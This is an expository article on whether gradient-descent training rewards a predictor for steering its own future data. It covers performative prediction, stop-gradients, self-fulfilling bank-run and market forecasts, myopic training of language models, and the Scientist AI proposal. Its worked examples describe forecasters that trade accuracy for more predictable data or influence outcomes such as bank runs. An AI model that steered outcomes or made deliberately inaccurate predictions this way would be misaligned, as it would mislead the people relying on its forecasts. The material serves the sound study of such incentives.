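# Why per-example gradient descent does not optimize a predictor's future training data

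## How a predictor is trained on data it influences

In machine learning, a predictor is a program that estimates something nobody has yet observed, such as the next word of a text or the efficiency of a solar cell that has not been built. Engineers collect examples and run a procedure, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent, that adjusts numbers inside the program until its estimates are close to the recorded answers. The program can often affect the source of its examples, although textbook treatments assume it cannot. In an example from Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025), a forecast of inflation changes what consumers do and so changes inflation. A model that ranks chemical compounds determines which compounds a laboratory tests, and the test results become the model's next training data.

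Researchers have argued since at least 2019 that training would not teach such a predictor to bring about data that are easy to forecast. The training procedure treats each example as fixed, so it never credits an output with the data that the output led to. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely on this argument in their design for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions about the world without any stake in the effects of its answers. They write that attempts to manipulate the collection of future data are "unrewarded by the current training ...", since the dataset does not change during a training run.

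### One step of gradient descent

The adjustable numbers inside a predictor are its parameters. Large language models have billions of them, but one is enough to show the procedure. Take a predictor that multiplies its input x by a single parameter θ and outputs the product. The input is 2 and the parameter is currently 3, so the prediction is 6. Someone then measures the true value, the label y, and gets 10. A loss function turns the miss into one number, which training tries to make small. Squared error is a common choice:

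L(θ) = (θx − y)² = (6 − 10)² = 16

The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, that is, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter moves. Here there is only one:

dL/dθ = 2(θx − y)x = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16

The derivative is negative, so raising θ lowers the loss. A step of gradient descent subtracts from θ the derivative times a small constant called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.05, θ goes from 3 to 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The prediction for the same input rises to 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step uses another example. The method is called "stochastic" because each step uses one example, or a small batch, picked at random, while plain gradient descent averages over the whole dataset.

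This calculation treats the input, 2, and the label, 10, as constants. The derivative, called the per-example gradient here, measures how the loss would change with θ if the example stayed fixed. The calculation is the same whether the 10 came from a thermometer on a remote island or from a market that moved because of the predictor's forecast last week.

Training software finds derivatives by working backwards through the operations that produced the loss. It stops at the data, because a stored measurement has no recorded operations behind it. Sometimes the model itself produces a quantity in the loss, but the programmer wants the software to treat it like stored data, and uses an instruction called a stop-gradient. As Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) state in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, a stop-gradient leaves the quantity's value unchanged on the forward pass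 and sets its derivative to zero on the backward pass.

The stop-gradient instruction can change the direction of the update. Suppose the program had computed the label itself, as 1 + 3θ, which also gives 10 when θ is 3. The loss is still 16. With a stop-gradient on the label, the derivative is still −16, and the step raises θ. Without it, the derivative also includes the label's dependence on θ and comes to 2 × (−4) × (2 − 3) = +8, so the step lowers θ. Shen and colleagues call an update that differentiates only some occurrences of the model a semi-gradient. Such an update is not the gradient of the original loss. It may not be the gradient of any objective, in which case training can cycle indefinitely without making progress.

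When the label comes from the outside world, the training program needs no explicit stop-gradient instruction. Consumers who react to a forecast change the label, but their reactions are not operations in the program, so they add nothing to the derivative. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses a forecaster in this position and shows that its average update omits the effect of the forecast on the outcome.

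### The training loop

Some laboratories already use a model's predictions to choose experiments, then retrain the model on the results. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces this loop to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery. In the "self-driving laboratories" that followed, a model makes predictions, software selects an experiment, machines run it and measure the result, and the model learns from that result before the next selection. The model is typically a surrogate, a statistical stand-in for the experiment. Scragg (2026), in *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials*, describes how it helps find the conditions likely to yield the most information towards some goal. The loop can also run on text. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, imagines asking a language model to name a promising solar-cell material,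 then training it further on journal articles about whatever material it names.

Suppose a laboratory with a cruder selection rule studies two solar-cell materials. Cells of material A convert 12% of light on average, with little variation between measurements (a variance of 0.01). Cells of material B convert 15% on average but vary widely (a variance of 9). The model keeps one efficiency forecast for each material. Every week the laboratory measures one cell of each, then makes and measures ten more cells of whichever material has the higher forecast. The model trains on all twelve results.

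The expected squared error on a measurement is its variance plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the true average. If the model accurately forecasts 12 for A and 15 for B, the laboratory makes ten more cells of B, and the expected loss for the week is 0.01 + 9 + 90, or about 99. If the model instead forecasts 11 for B, the single cell of B has a higher expected loss, 9 + 16 = 25, but the ten extra cells are now of A and add only 0.1 in total. The week's expected loss is then about 25, roughly a quarter of the accurate model's, but the laboratory works mostly on the inferior material.

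A predictor's future loss can fall because its predictions improve or because its data become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes this distinction for a system that predicts what users will click. The system can learn its users' tastes, or it can change which users it has until their clicks are easy to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in the distribution of an algorithm's data that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. If a crash-prediction system is trained on summer driving and then used in snow, the shift is not auto-induced, because the weather caused it.

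A predictor can change the inputs, as when the laboratory makes more cells of A, or the relation between inputs and labels, as when an inflation forecast alters inflation. Neither change is bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that prevents the collision it predicted, as it is meant to. The accurate forecast of 15 for material B also shapes the laboratory's data, and makes them harder to predict. Steering is the narrower case of producing outputs that make later training data easier to predict but are less accurate now. The forecast of 11 is steering, and it adds 16 to the loss on the one cell of B.

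Gradient descent corrects the low forecast for B. Suppose B's weekly cell measures 15, its average, and the learning rate is 0.1. The derivative for B's forecast is 2 × (11 − 15) = −8, so the forecast rises to 11.8, and then to 12.44 after the same result the next week. B's forecast is now above A's 12, so the laboratory switches to B. The ten easy measurements of A did not prevent this, because their derivatives were close to zero and applied to A's forecast, which did not cause those measurements.

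### Incentives that are present, hidden or pursued

In the laboratory example, low forecasts for B would reduce the loss. Whether gradient descent pushes towards those forecasts and whether the finished model makes them are separate questions. Krueger and colleagues define terms for these distinctions. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

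In many settings where predictions affect outcomes, predictors have an incentive to steer those outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies scoring rules that reward honest forecasts when forecasts don't affect events. It shows that when forecasts do affect events, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

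An incentive can exist without the learning algorithm responding to it, and practitioners routinely rely on this. For example, a model would score higher on a test set if it could fit the test questions. Krueger and colleagues point out that developers withhold the test set, which hides this incentive from the learner without removing it. They warn that a developer who does not know what is hiding an incentive may reveal it to the learner through a seemingly harmless change to the algorithm. In their small experiments, plain gradient descent left the incentive to steer future data hidden, and adding an outer loop that selects among models could reveal it.

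The second and third claims do not imply each other. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it lacks capacity or data, or by luck, so behaviour alone is weak evidence about which incentives an algorithm hides. Hiding an incentive also does not prevent the behaviour it would reward. A model with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally, and it has no incentive to keep them as they are.

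### The argument and its premises

The argument about per-example gradient descent concerns the second claim, the response of the learning algorithm. It runs as follows.

1. Every update follows the derivative of the loss on the current example, and nothing else changes the parameters or chooses between models.
2. In that derivative the example is a constant, even if an earlier output helped to bring it about.
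3. Therefore no update rewards an output for the data that it later causes.

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) gives an early version of this argument. Suppose a network could accept a small loss on one example to make a later one much easier to predict. Training on the first example discourages this manipulation. Training on the later example reinforces the parts of the network that used the easier data, which may not be the parts that made it easier. A reader of Byrnes's post made the same point, writing that gradient descent involves "no explicit global optimization for prediction accuracy". Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards its actions bring, is the usual contrast. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* argues that systems trained this way are agents, and that systems trained by supervised learning are not, because reinforcement learning is sensitive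 to how outputs affect later inputs.

Demski also saw a gap between the premises and the conclusion. The parts of a network that make later data easy to predict may, by chance, also help predict that data, and an update on it would then strengthen them. He thought this situation was fragile, because other parts that give the same easy answers without the extra loss from manipulation would also be strengthened and could displace the manipulative parts. This is a plausibility argument, and it depends on such competing parts existing. The problem cannot arise in the two-material laboratory, where each forecast is a separate number, but it can in a neural network, where most outputs depend on the same parameters.

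Even a sound argument about updates would leave the third claim partly open. Byrnes accepts, and had himself argued a few weeks earlier, that training does not reward a model for making its data predictable, but he doubts that this settles how a capable model behaves. To predict one word well, a model has to form expectations about the longer passage around it. Suppose it represents that answering X will cause Y, and Y looks unlikely. It should then raise the probability of Y. If it lowers the probability of X instead, that reasoning error is enough to let the consequences of an answer influence which answer it chooses. Hudson describes other ways this could happen, including a model that has learned to search for high-scoring predictions, and one that trained only on historical data and then generalises badly to a setting where its outputs affect what happens.

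Eight training set-ups put pressure on the argument at different points.

| Training set-up | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A one-number forecaster whose forecasts change its data | Premise 2 in its plainest form: the outcome depends on the parameter, and the derivative ignores the dependence |
| A language model trained on fixed text | Premise 2 where there is no influence to ignore, because the text predates the model |
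| A predictor trained by backpropagating through its own future inputs | Premise 2, when the software can trace a later input back to an earlier output |
| A predictor with a differentiable rule for choosing experiments | Premise 2, when the choice of the next example is itself part of the computation |
| A reward predictor that uses the same parameters every round | The inference to the conclusion: an update on today's example also alters the parameters behind earlier outputs |
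| A model retrained on its own filtered outputs | Premise 1, when a filter decides which outputs become examples |
| Predictors selected by an outer loop | Premise 1, when a second process compares whole models and keeps some of them |
| The Scientist AI proposal | Whether one complete design can keep both premises true |

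## A one-number forecaster whose forecasts change its data

Suppose an agency publishes one number t each morning, a forecast between 0 and 1 of how far a price will move that day. The actual movement, y, averages 0 whatever the agency publishes, so the accurate forecast is 0. But a higher forecast leads a central bank to do more to calm trading, which makes the variance of y equal to 1 − t. The agency adjusts t by gradient descent on the squared error, (y − t)².

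As with the solar cells, the expected loss is the variance plus the squared gap between forecast and average:

L(t) = (1 − t) + t²

The accurate forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 1. A forecast of 0.5 is half a unit too high on average, but it halves the variance, which gives the lowest possible expected loss, 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Publishing 0.5 would therefore be steering, but gradient descent still takes the forecast to 0.

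### The two parts of the gradient

The forecast enters L(t) twice, because the loss function compares it with the outcome and the market reacts to it. To keep these apart, write t₁ for the forecast in the comparison and t₂ for the forecast that the market sees:

L(t₁, t₂) = (1 − t₂) + t₁²

The derivative with respect to t₁ is 2t₁. This direct part of the gradient measures how expected loss changes with the prediction while the data distribution stays fixed. The derivative with respect to t₂ is −1. This data part measures how expected loss changes through the forecast's effect on the data. The agency publishes a single number, so t₁ and t₂ both equal t, and the full gradient is 2t − 1. It is zero at t = 0.5, while the direct part alone is zero at t = 0.

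Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive this split for models in general. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on an example z, and let p(z; θ) be the probability density of z when the model with parameters θ is in use. The expected loss is

L(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz

and, if the density changes smoothly with θ, the product rule gives

∇L(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ) dz

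The integral with ∇ℓ is the direct part. It is the average of the per-example gradient over the current data, so a learner can estimate it from the examples it receives. The integral with ∇p is the data part. Since ∇p equals p times ∇ log p, the data part is also an average over the current data:

data part = E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇ log p(z; θ)]

Here each example's loss is weighted by the rate at which changing the parameters would make that example more common. Averaging these weighted losses to estimate a gradient is called the score-function method, or REINFORCE. If the agency's price movements follow a normal distribution, raising t makes large movements rarer and small ones more common. Large movements account for most of the loss, and the weighted average is −1.

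To compute the weights, a learner would need to know how the market responds to forecasts, and a price record does not contain this. If the forecast is 0.5 and the price rises by 1.2, the per-example gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 1.2) = −1.4. If the price falls by 1.2 instead, it is 3.4. These average to 1, which is 2t. More days of data make the estimate of 2t more precise but do not supply the missing −1.

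The omission results from the order of differentiating and averaging. As Oesterheld and colleagues show, stochastic gradient training differentiates the score on an outcome that has already happened, then averages over outcomes. Computing the full gradient requires averaging first and then differentiating. The order matters only when the distribution of outcomes depends on the forecast.

### Training that starts from the best forecast

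The agency's forecast moves away from 0.5 even if training starts there. With a step size of 0.1 and the gradient averaged over many days, the forecast changes as follows.

| Forecast | Variance of the data | Loss incurred | Next forecast | Loss of the next forecast on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.702 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.782 | 0.256 | 0.746 |

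Each update lowers the loss on the data already in hand. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut the loss from 0.75 to 0.66 if the market did not react. But the central bank does less, so the variance rises to 0.6 and the agency's loss is 0.76. The forecast shrinks by a fifth at every step and approaches 0, while the loss rises towards 1.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, split the effect of any model change in the same way. Learning is the change in loss on the current data. Steering is the further change in loss when the data respond, and they use that term whether or not the new model is less accurate. If the agency moved from 0 to 0.5, the loss on the current data would rise from 1 to 1.25, and the market's response would then lower it by 0.5, to 0.75. An update based only on the rise of 0.25 will never make this move, because it leaves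 out the later fall.

The survey is named after its field, performative prediction. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning theory and analyses two training procedures. In repeated risk minimisation, the developer deploys a model (puts it into use), collects the resulting data, finds the model that fits those data best, and deploys that one. In repeated gradient descent, the developer takes one gradient step on the new data before deploying again. The agency trains its model by repeated gradient descent. Both procedures leave out the data part.

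*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to learners that receive one example at a time. A learner may deploy after every update or make many updates between deployments, as a laboratory does if it retrains its model once a month. In the paper's experiments, deploying after every update generally worked better when the model had little effect on its data, and waiting worked better when the effect was strong.

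### Stable and optimal models

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data that its own use produces. For the agency, 0 is stable and 0.5 is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. In one version of their example, a forecaster sees a signal and announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ. The true probability is 0.7 + 0.1θ, because the announcement sways the coin slightly. (With the opposite signal, everything is mirrored.) The stable value of θ is 0.222, at which the forecaster announces 72.2% and the coin lands heads 72.2% of the time. The optimal value is 0.25, at which the forecaster announces 75% but the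 coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating makes the coin a little more predictable, and the expected squared error falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

Stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response by a number ε: changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε. They prove that the distance between any stable point and any optimal point is at most

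2 L ε / γ

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data point moves, and γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters move. A weak response or a sharply curved loss keeps them close.

Similar quantities determine whether retraining settles down. Let β be an upper bound on how fast the per-example gradient changes as the data or the parameters change. If ε is smaller than γ/β, each round of full retraining brings the model closer to a unique stable point. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that γ/β is a sharp threshold for repeated gradient descent too, since beyond it the procedure never settles in some cases. These theorems assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction of parameter space. That holds for squared error on a single number but not for neural networks in general, so for large models the theorems are only a guide to what can happen.

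Stable and optimal models are sometimes the same. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a traffic service whose forecasts are partly self-defeating, because drivers avoid a route with a long predicted time. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 12, and every minute the service predicts above 30 removes half a minute of real delay. On a rainy day the stable forecast is 38 minutes, and the trip then takes 30 + 12 − 4 = 38. The forecast has no error, so steering traffic could not make it more accurate. The agency's stable forecast is also as accurate as possible for the market it produces, but that market's variance leaves an error that a different forecast could reduce.

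In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue for minimising the full loss directly, because stable solutions can be far from optimal. Izzo and colleagues give a simple linear case. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the data z have mean a₁θ + a₀, and the loss is θz. The expected loss is therefore a₁θ² + a₀θ, and for positive a₁ its minimum is at −a₀/(2a₁), if that is in range. The direct part is the mean of the data, which is zero at −a₀/a₁. If repeated gradient descent settles inside the range, it settles there, at twice the optimal parameter.

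Full retraining does worse. For example, when a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5, using θ = 1 produces data that average 1.5, so the best fit is −1. Using θ = −1 then produces data that average −0.5, so the best fit is +1. If the data are not too noisy, the model alternates between −1 and +1 indefinitely. Repeated gradient descent takes small steps and settles at −0.5, where the expected loss is 0. The optimum is −0.25, where the expected loss is −0.0625.

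Pricing gives a familiar example of the factor of two. Suppose a shop sells 10 − θ units a day on average at a price of θ. Revenue peaks at a price of 5, where the shop earns 25 a day. A pricing program that treats yesterday's sales as fixed calculates that any higher price would have earned more, so it keeps raising the price until it reaches 10 and nobody buys. This program lacks the data part, so it does not set prices to influence customers, but its price increases still drive them away.

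### Putting the data part back

For a shop, leaving out the data part of the gradient is a defect, and much of the research on performative prediction tries to restore it. Izzo and colleagues' performative gradient descent (PerfGD) estimates the data part from the record of past deployments. The developer has to assume a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with a fixed variance, in which only some quantity like the mean depends on the model.

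1. Deploy the current model, collect data, and estimate the quantity that depends on the model.
2. Average the per-example gradients to get the direct part.
3. Compare the estimates from recent deployments with the parameters used in each, and fit the slope that relates them.
4. Combine this slope with the formula for the data part, add the direct part, and take a step.

The first few updates are ordinary repeated gradient descent, since the method needs some history before it can fit a slope.

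The agency could apply the same idea to its variance. Suppose it measured a variance of 0.5 after publishing 0.5, and a variance of 0.6 after publishing 0.4. The slope is 0.1 divided by −0.1, or −1. The expected loss rises one for one with the variance, so the estimate of the data part is also −1. Adding this to the ordinary gradient of 0.8 at 0.4 gives an estimated full gradient of −0.2. The next forecast therefore rises to 0.42, whereas ordinary training would lower it to 0.32. Ordinary training doesn't compare the two variances, even though the agency has already measured both.

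Izzo and colleagues compared PerfGD with repeated gradient descent in simulations. PerfGD's loss was about 9% lower in a model of spam filtering in which spammers adapt, and less than a tenth as large in a regression problem where the stable point is far from the optimal point.

Their convergence proofs cover a narrow range of cases, mainly one-dimensional normal data with a fixed variance. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems under Performative Prediction* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for many more distributions and losses. At every step, its method deploys slightly altered copies of the current model and measures how the data differ, so it doesn't rely on the history of past models. The agency would publish 0.41 on some days and 0.39 on others, find variances of 0.59 and 0.61, and get the same slope of −1. The main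 version needs two altered copies for every parameter, which is feasible for a list of prices but not for a network with billions of parameters. This term would be hard to add to a large model's training by accident.

A learner can also restore the data part without a model of the distribution. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it could try forecasts at random, record the average score of each, and publish the one with the best average. The agency would find an average loss of 1 for a forecast of 0 and 0.75 for a forecast of 0.5, so it would publish 0.5. Policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique that makes outputs more likely when they score well, lead to the same forecast. Both methods leave the loss function and the market unchanged. The forecast becomes a steering one because the learner compares scores that include each forecast's effect.

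*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, groups published algorithms by whether they target stability or optimality. It lists stochastic gradient descent and its variants under stability and PerfGD under optimality.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a reward for influence

Leaving out the data part can be an advantage if the aim is an honest forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasters that report probabilities. They count a forecast as honest if it matches the probabilities that hold once it is public, and they call such a forecast a fixed point. Write f(p) for the true probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. With squared error, the direct part is proportional to p − f(p), so each step moves the forecast towards the probability that it currently produces, and training can settle only where the two are equal. The same holds for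 other strictly proper scoring rules, which reward honest reports when reports have no influence, provided that the rules are smooth and strictly curved.

There may be several fixed points. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The response is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

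which gives fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the first forecast is 55%. The true probability is then 53.8%, so training lowers the forecast, which reassures readers and lowers the probability further, until both reach 10%. If the first forecast is 65%, the true probability is 66.0%, and the same process carries both up to 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable, because training moves away from it on either side.

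No update here rewards a forecast for causing or preventing a run. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the forecaster gains nothing by ending at one rather than the other. Yet a difference of ten percentage points in the first forecast determines whether the chance of a run ends up at 10% or 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues write that the fixed point reached depends on contingent facts such as the starting point. They see this as a safety advantage because the system does not select a fixed point to further any goal. But nothing ensures that it reaches the harmless one either, and the Scientist AI design needs a separate rule for such cases.

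A forecaster trained on the full gradient could behave worse. Announcing a run as certain raises its true probability to 94.6% and cuts the expected squared error to 0.054, the lowest any forecast can achieve. The best-scoring forecast is inaccurate and also makes the run most likely. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random environments, each with five possible outcomes, to see how common such inaccuracy is. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. Training on the direct part of the gradient removes the reward for that kind of error.

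It does not remove the forecaster's influence. As it moved from 0.5 to 0, the agency's forecast doubled the market's variance, and the newspaper's forecast can ruin a bank. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model receives never contradict it. If a newspaper forecasts a 90% chance of a run and runs happen 90% of the time, its records contain no evidence that a forecast of 10% would have been equally accurate.

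Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also recount why self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to avoid. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true despite its influence whenever the outcome responds to it continuously. On a plot of the outcome against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals its outcome. The curve can meet the diagonal more than once, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, notes that a model can in general have more than one stable point.

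### When no single forecast is stable

Continuity often fails in practice because people act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students receive extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so their actual chance of graduating jumps at that point.

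Perdomo and colleagues reduce the problem to forecasting one number. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so no forecast is stable, because none matches the outcome it produces. Full retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. Gradient descent with small steps keeps it near one half, since each outcome moves the forecast back toward the cutoff.

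Farina and Perdomo prove that this hovering is an instance of a general pattern among no-regret learners, whose average loss over time comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent is a no-regret learner when its step sizes are suitable and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters. A mixture that picks at random, for each prediction, from all the models such a learner has passed through becomes performatively stable as training goes on, however the data respond to the models. Earlier theorems assumed that the data respond weakly and smoothly. That assumption is hard to drop for single models, because a stable one may not exist, and when the response is strong, finding one can be as hard as solving a class of equilibrium problems with no known efficient general method.

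Farina and Perdomo conclude that gradient descent and similar methods naturally prevent runaway feedback loops. This is reassuring about endless retraining, but we can infer little from it about where the process ends. Regret compares the learner with other models on the data that the learner's own models produced. The newspaper that forecasts 90% has no regret, because no other forecast would have done better on the runs that occurred. Oesterheld and colleagues note that regret can also be measured by scoring each rival on the data that rival would have caused, and that learners with no regret in this sense converge on optimal forecasts.

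A model can influence its data without being rewarded for doing so, so an operator who wants to know whether this is happening has to test for it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment for models that sort a stream of cases into classes. For a time, the operator replaces some or all of the model's predictions with a preset pattern, which gives one label to cases in some regions of the data and a different label elsewhere, and swaps the labels at regular intervals. If cases become more common wherever the pattern assigns a particular label, the predictions are attracting them, and if cases become rarer there, the predictions are driving them away. In simulated streams, the test detected strong effects reliably, missed weak ones when the intervals were short, and gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs.

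## A language model trained on fixed text

Developers pretrain language models mostly on text that people wrote before the model existed. Unlike the agency's forecast, which changed the market, a prediction made during pretraining cannot change the text, so the data part of the gradient is zero. Within each passage, however, the loss on a later word affects how the model learns to process earlier words. Training therefore rewards some computation for helping to predict later words, which is easy to mistake for a reward for steering the data.

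### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and training minimises the average loss over all positions.

Most language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer until the last layer turns it into a prediction. In every layer, attention updates the hidden state at each position using hidden states from earlier positions, but never from later ones. A hidden state therefore contributes to the prediction at its own position and supplies information to later positions.

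In an example from janus's *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a text begins "The Eiffel Tower". The next word is probably "is", and knowing where the tower stands does not help predict it. Language models still retrieve facts such as the location when the name first appears, and use those facts if a later word depends on them.

The gradient explains how a model can learn to do this. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but we can write θᵢ for the copy used at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for a passage is

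∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i adjust the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there, while the terms with j > i adjust it to improve later predictions. A passage with 64 predictions has 64 same-position terms and 2,016 cross-position terms.

The cross-position terms all belong to the per-example gradient. The example is the whole passage, and the derivative holds every token in it fixed. They arise because the software computes the hidden states itself and can differentiate through them.

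### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The cross-position terms may matter little in practice if later positions need only what earlier positions would have computed without them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two possibilities. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because it will help at later ones, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the information that best serves the current prediction is also what later predictions need, so the model makes it available to them without being trained to do so.

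To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues trained models with the cross-position terms removed from the gradient, which they call myopic training. A myopic model still reads its earlier hidden states, but a stop-gradient treats them as constants during training. The loss at a later position can improve how that position uses an earlier hidden state, but not what the earlier position computes. The myopia gap, which is the rise in loss compared with ordinary training, measures how much pre-caching helps.

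A fully trained myopic model is the best fit given the hidden states that its own parameters produce. This is the same condition as performative stability, with hidden states in place of data. Ordinary training searches for the counterpart of a performatively optimal model, which is possible because the parameters affect later losses through the program's own computation.

The first experiment used a task that a small transformer can hardly solve without pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. The model has to output x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it is on. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up the previous ten in its second. But the sine at a position never helps with the output at that position, so only the losses at later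 positions can train the model to compute it.

| Probability that the switch is on | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

On this scale, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, and the myopic models do little better. When the switch is on 1% of the time, any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being useful, but ordinary training still teaches the model to compute it.

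The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier computation to use, but fell behind later.

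They also measured how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up at each position to help later ones. They trained another model solely to predict the next token, while a frozen copy of the ordinary model supplied the earlier hidden states. The new model's loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. For a model of this size, the results favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. janus had reported the same trend in informal experiments, without figures. The Pythia evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 evidence because the myopic versions started from models that had already been pretrained in the ordinary way. Part of their higher loss may come from having to adapt to a new training method.

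### Later tests

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a far larger gap. They trained very small models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is not directly comparable with Wu's 0.12, because the two studies used different texts and models and cut the gradient in different places. Attention reads a hidden state through learned conversions. Wu and colleagues let later losses train these conversions, while Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient before it reached them, which removes more of what the model could learn.

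With the gradient blocked, the small models learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones. Pre-caching contributed more to learning how far into the story a passage came, which is a less local property.

Rofin and colleagues also identified another way a position can acquire information it does not need. Because all positions share parameters, a calculation the model learns for one position also runs at the others. They traced both effects in a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The model tracked the contents of squares that did not affect which moves were legal next, though less accurately than those of relevant squares. The next-move loss did not detectably train the model to represent the irrelevant squares, but later losses and shared parameters did.

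Researchers can often read upcoming tokens out of a model's hidden states. Evidence from Gemma 2, a language model from Google, supports breadcrumbs rather than pre-caching as the explanation. Rofin and colleagues found that the components most useful for reading out upcoming tokens tended to be those that mattered for the immediate prediction.

If present and later predictions compete for the same hidden state, giving each its own should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by inserting an extra token after every token of text. The hidden state at the original token carries information forward, while the one at the extra token is used for the prediction and discarded soon afterwards. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

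Some of the improvement came from the extra computation. A control model that used the same amount of computation but assigned both jobs to the same hidden state also beat the standard transformer. The separated model was still about 0.02 better than the control at every size, so the competition between the two jobs is real, but its measured effect is small.

### The next input is the true token

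During pretraining, the model receives the true token after each prediction, whatever it predicted, so training does not reward predictions for making later text easier to predict. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes it from autoregressive generation, in which the model reads its own earlier outputs. In a transformer under teacher forcing, the probabilities predicted at each position enter only the loss at that position. Later positions can use the hidden states behind a prediction, but not the prediction itself.

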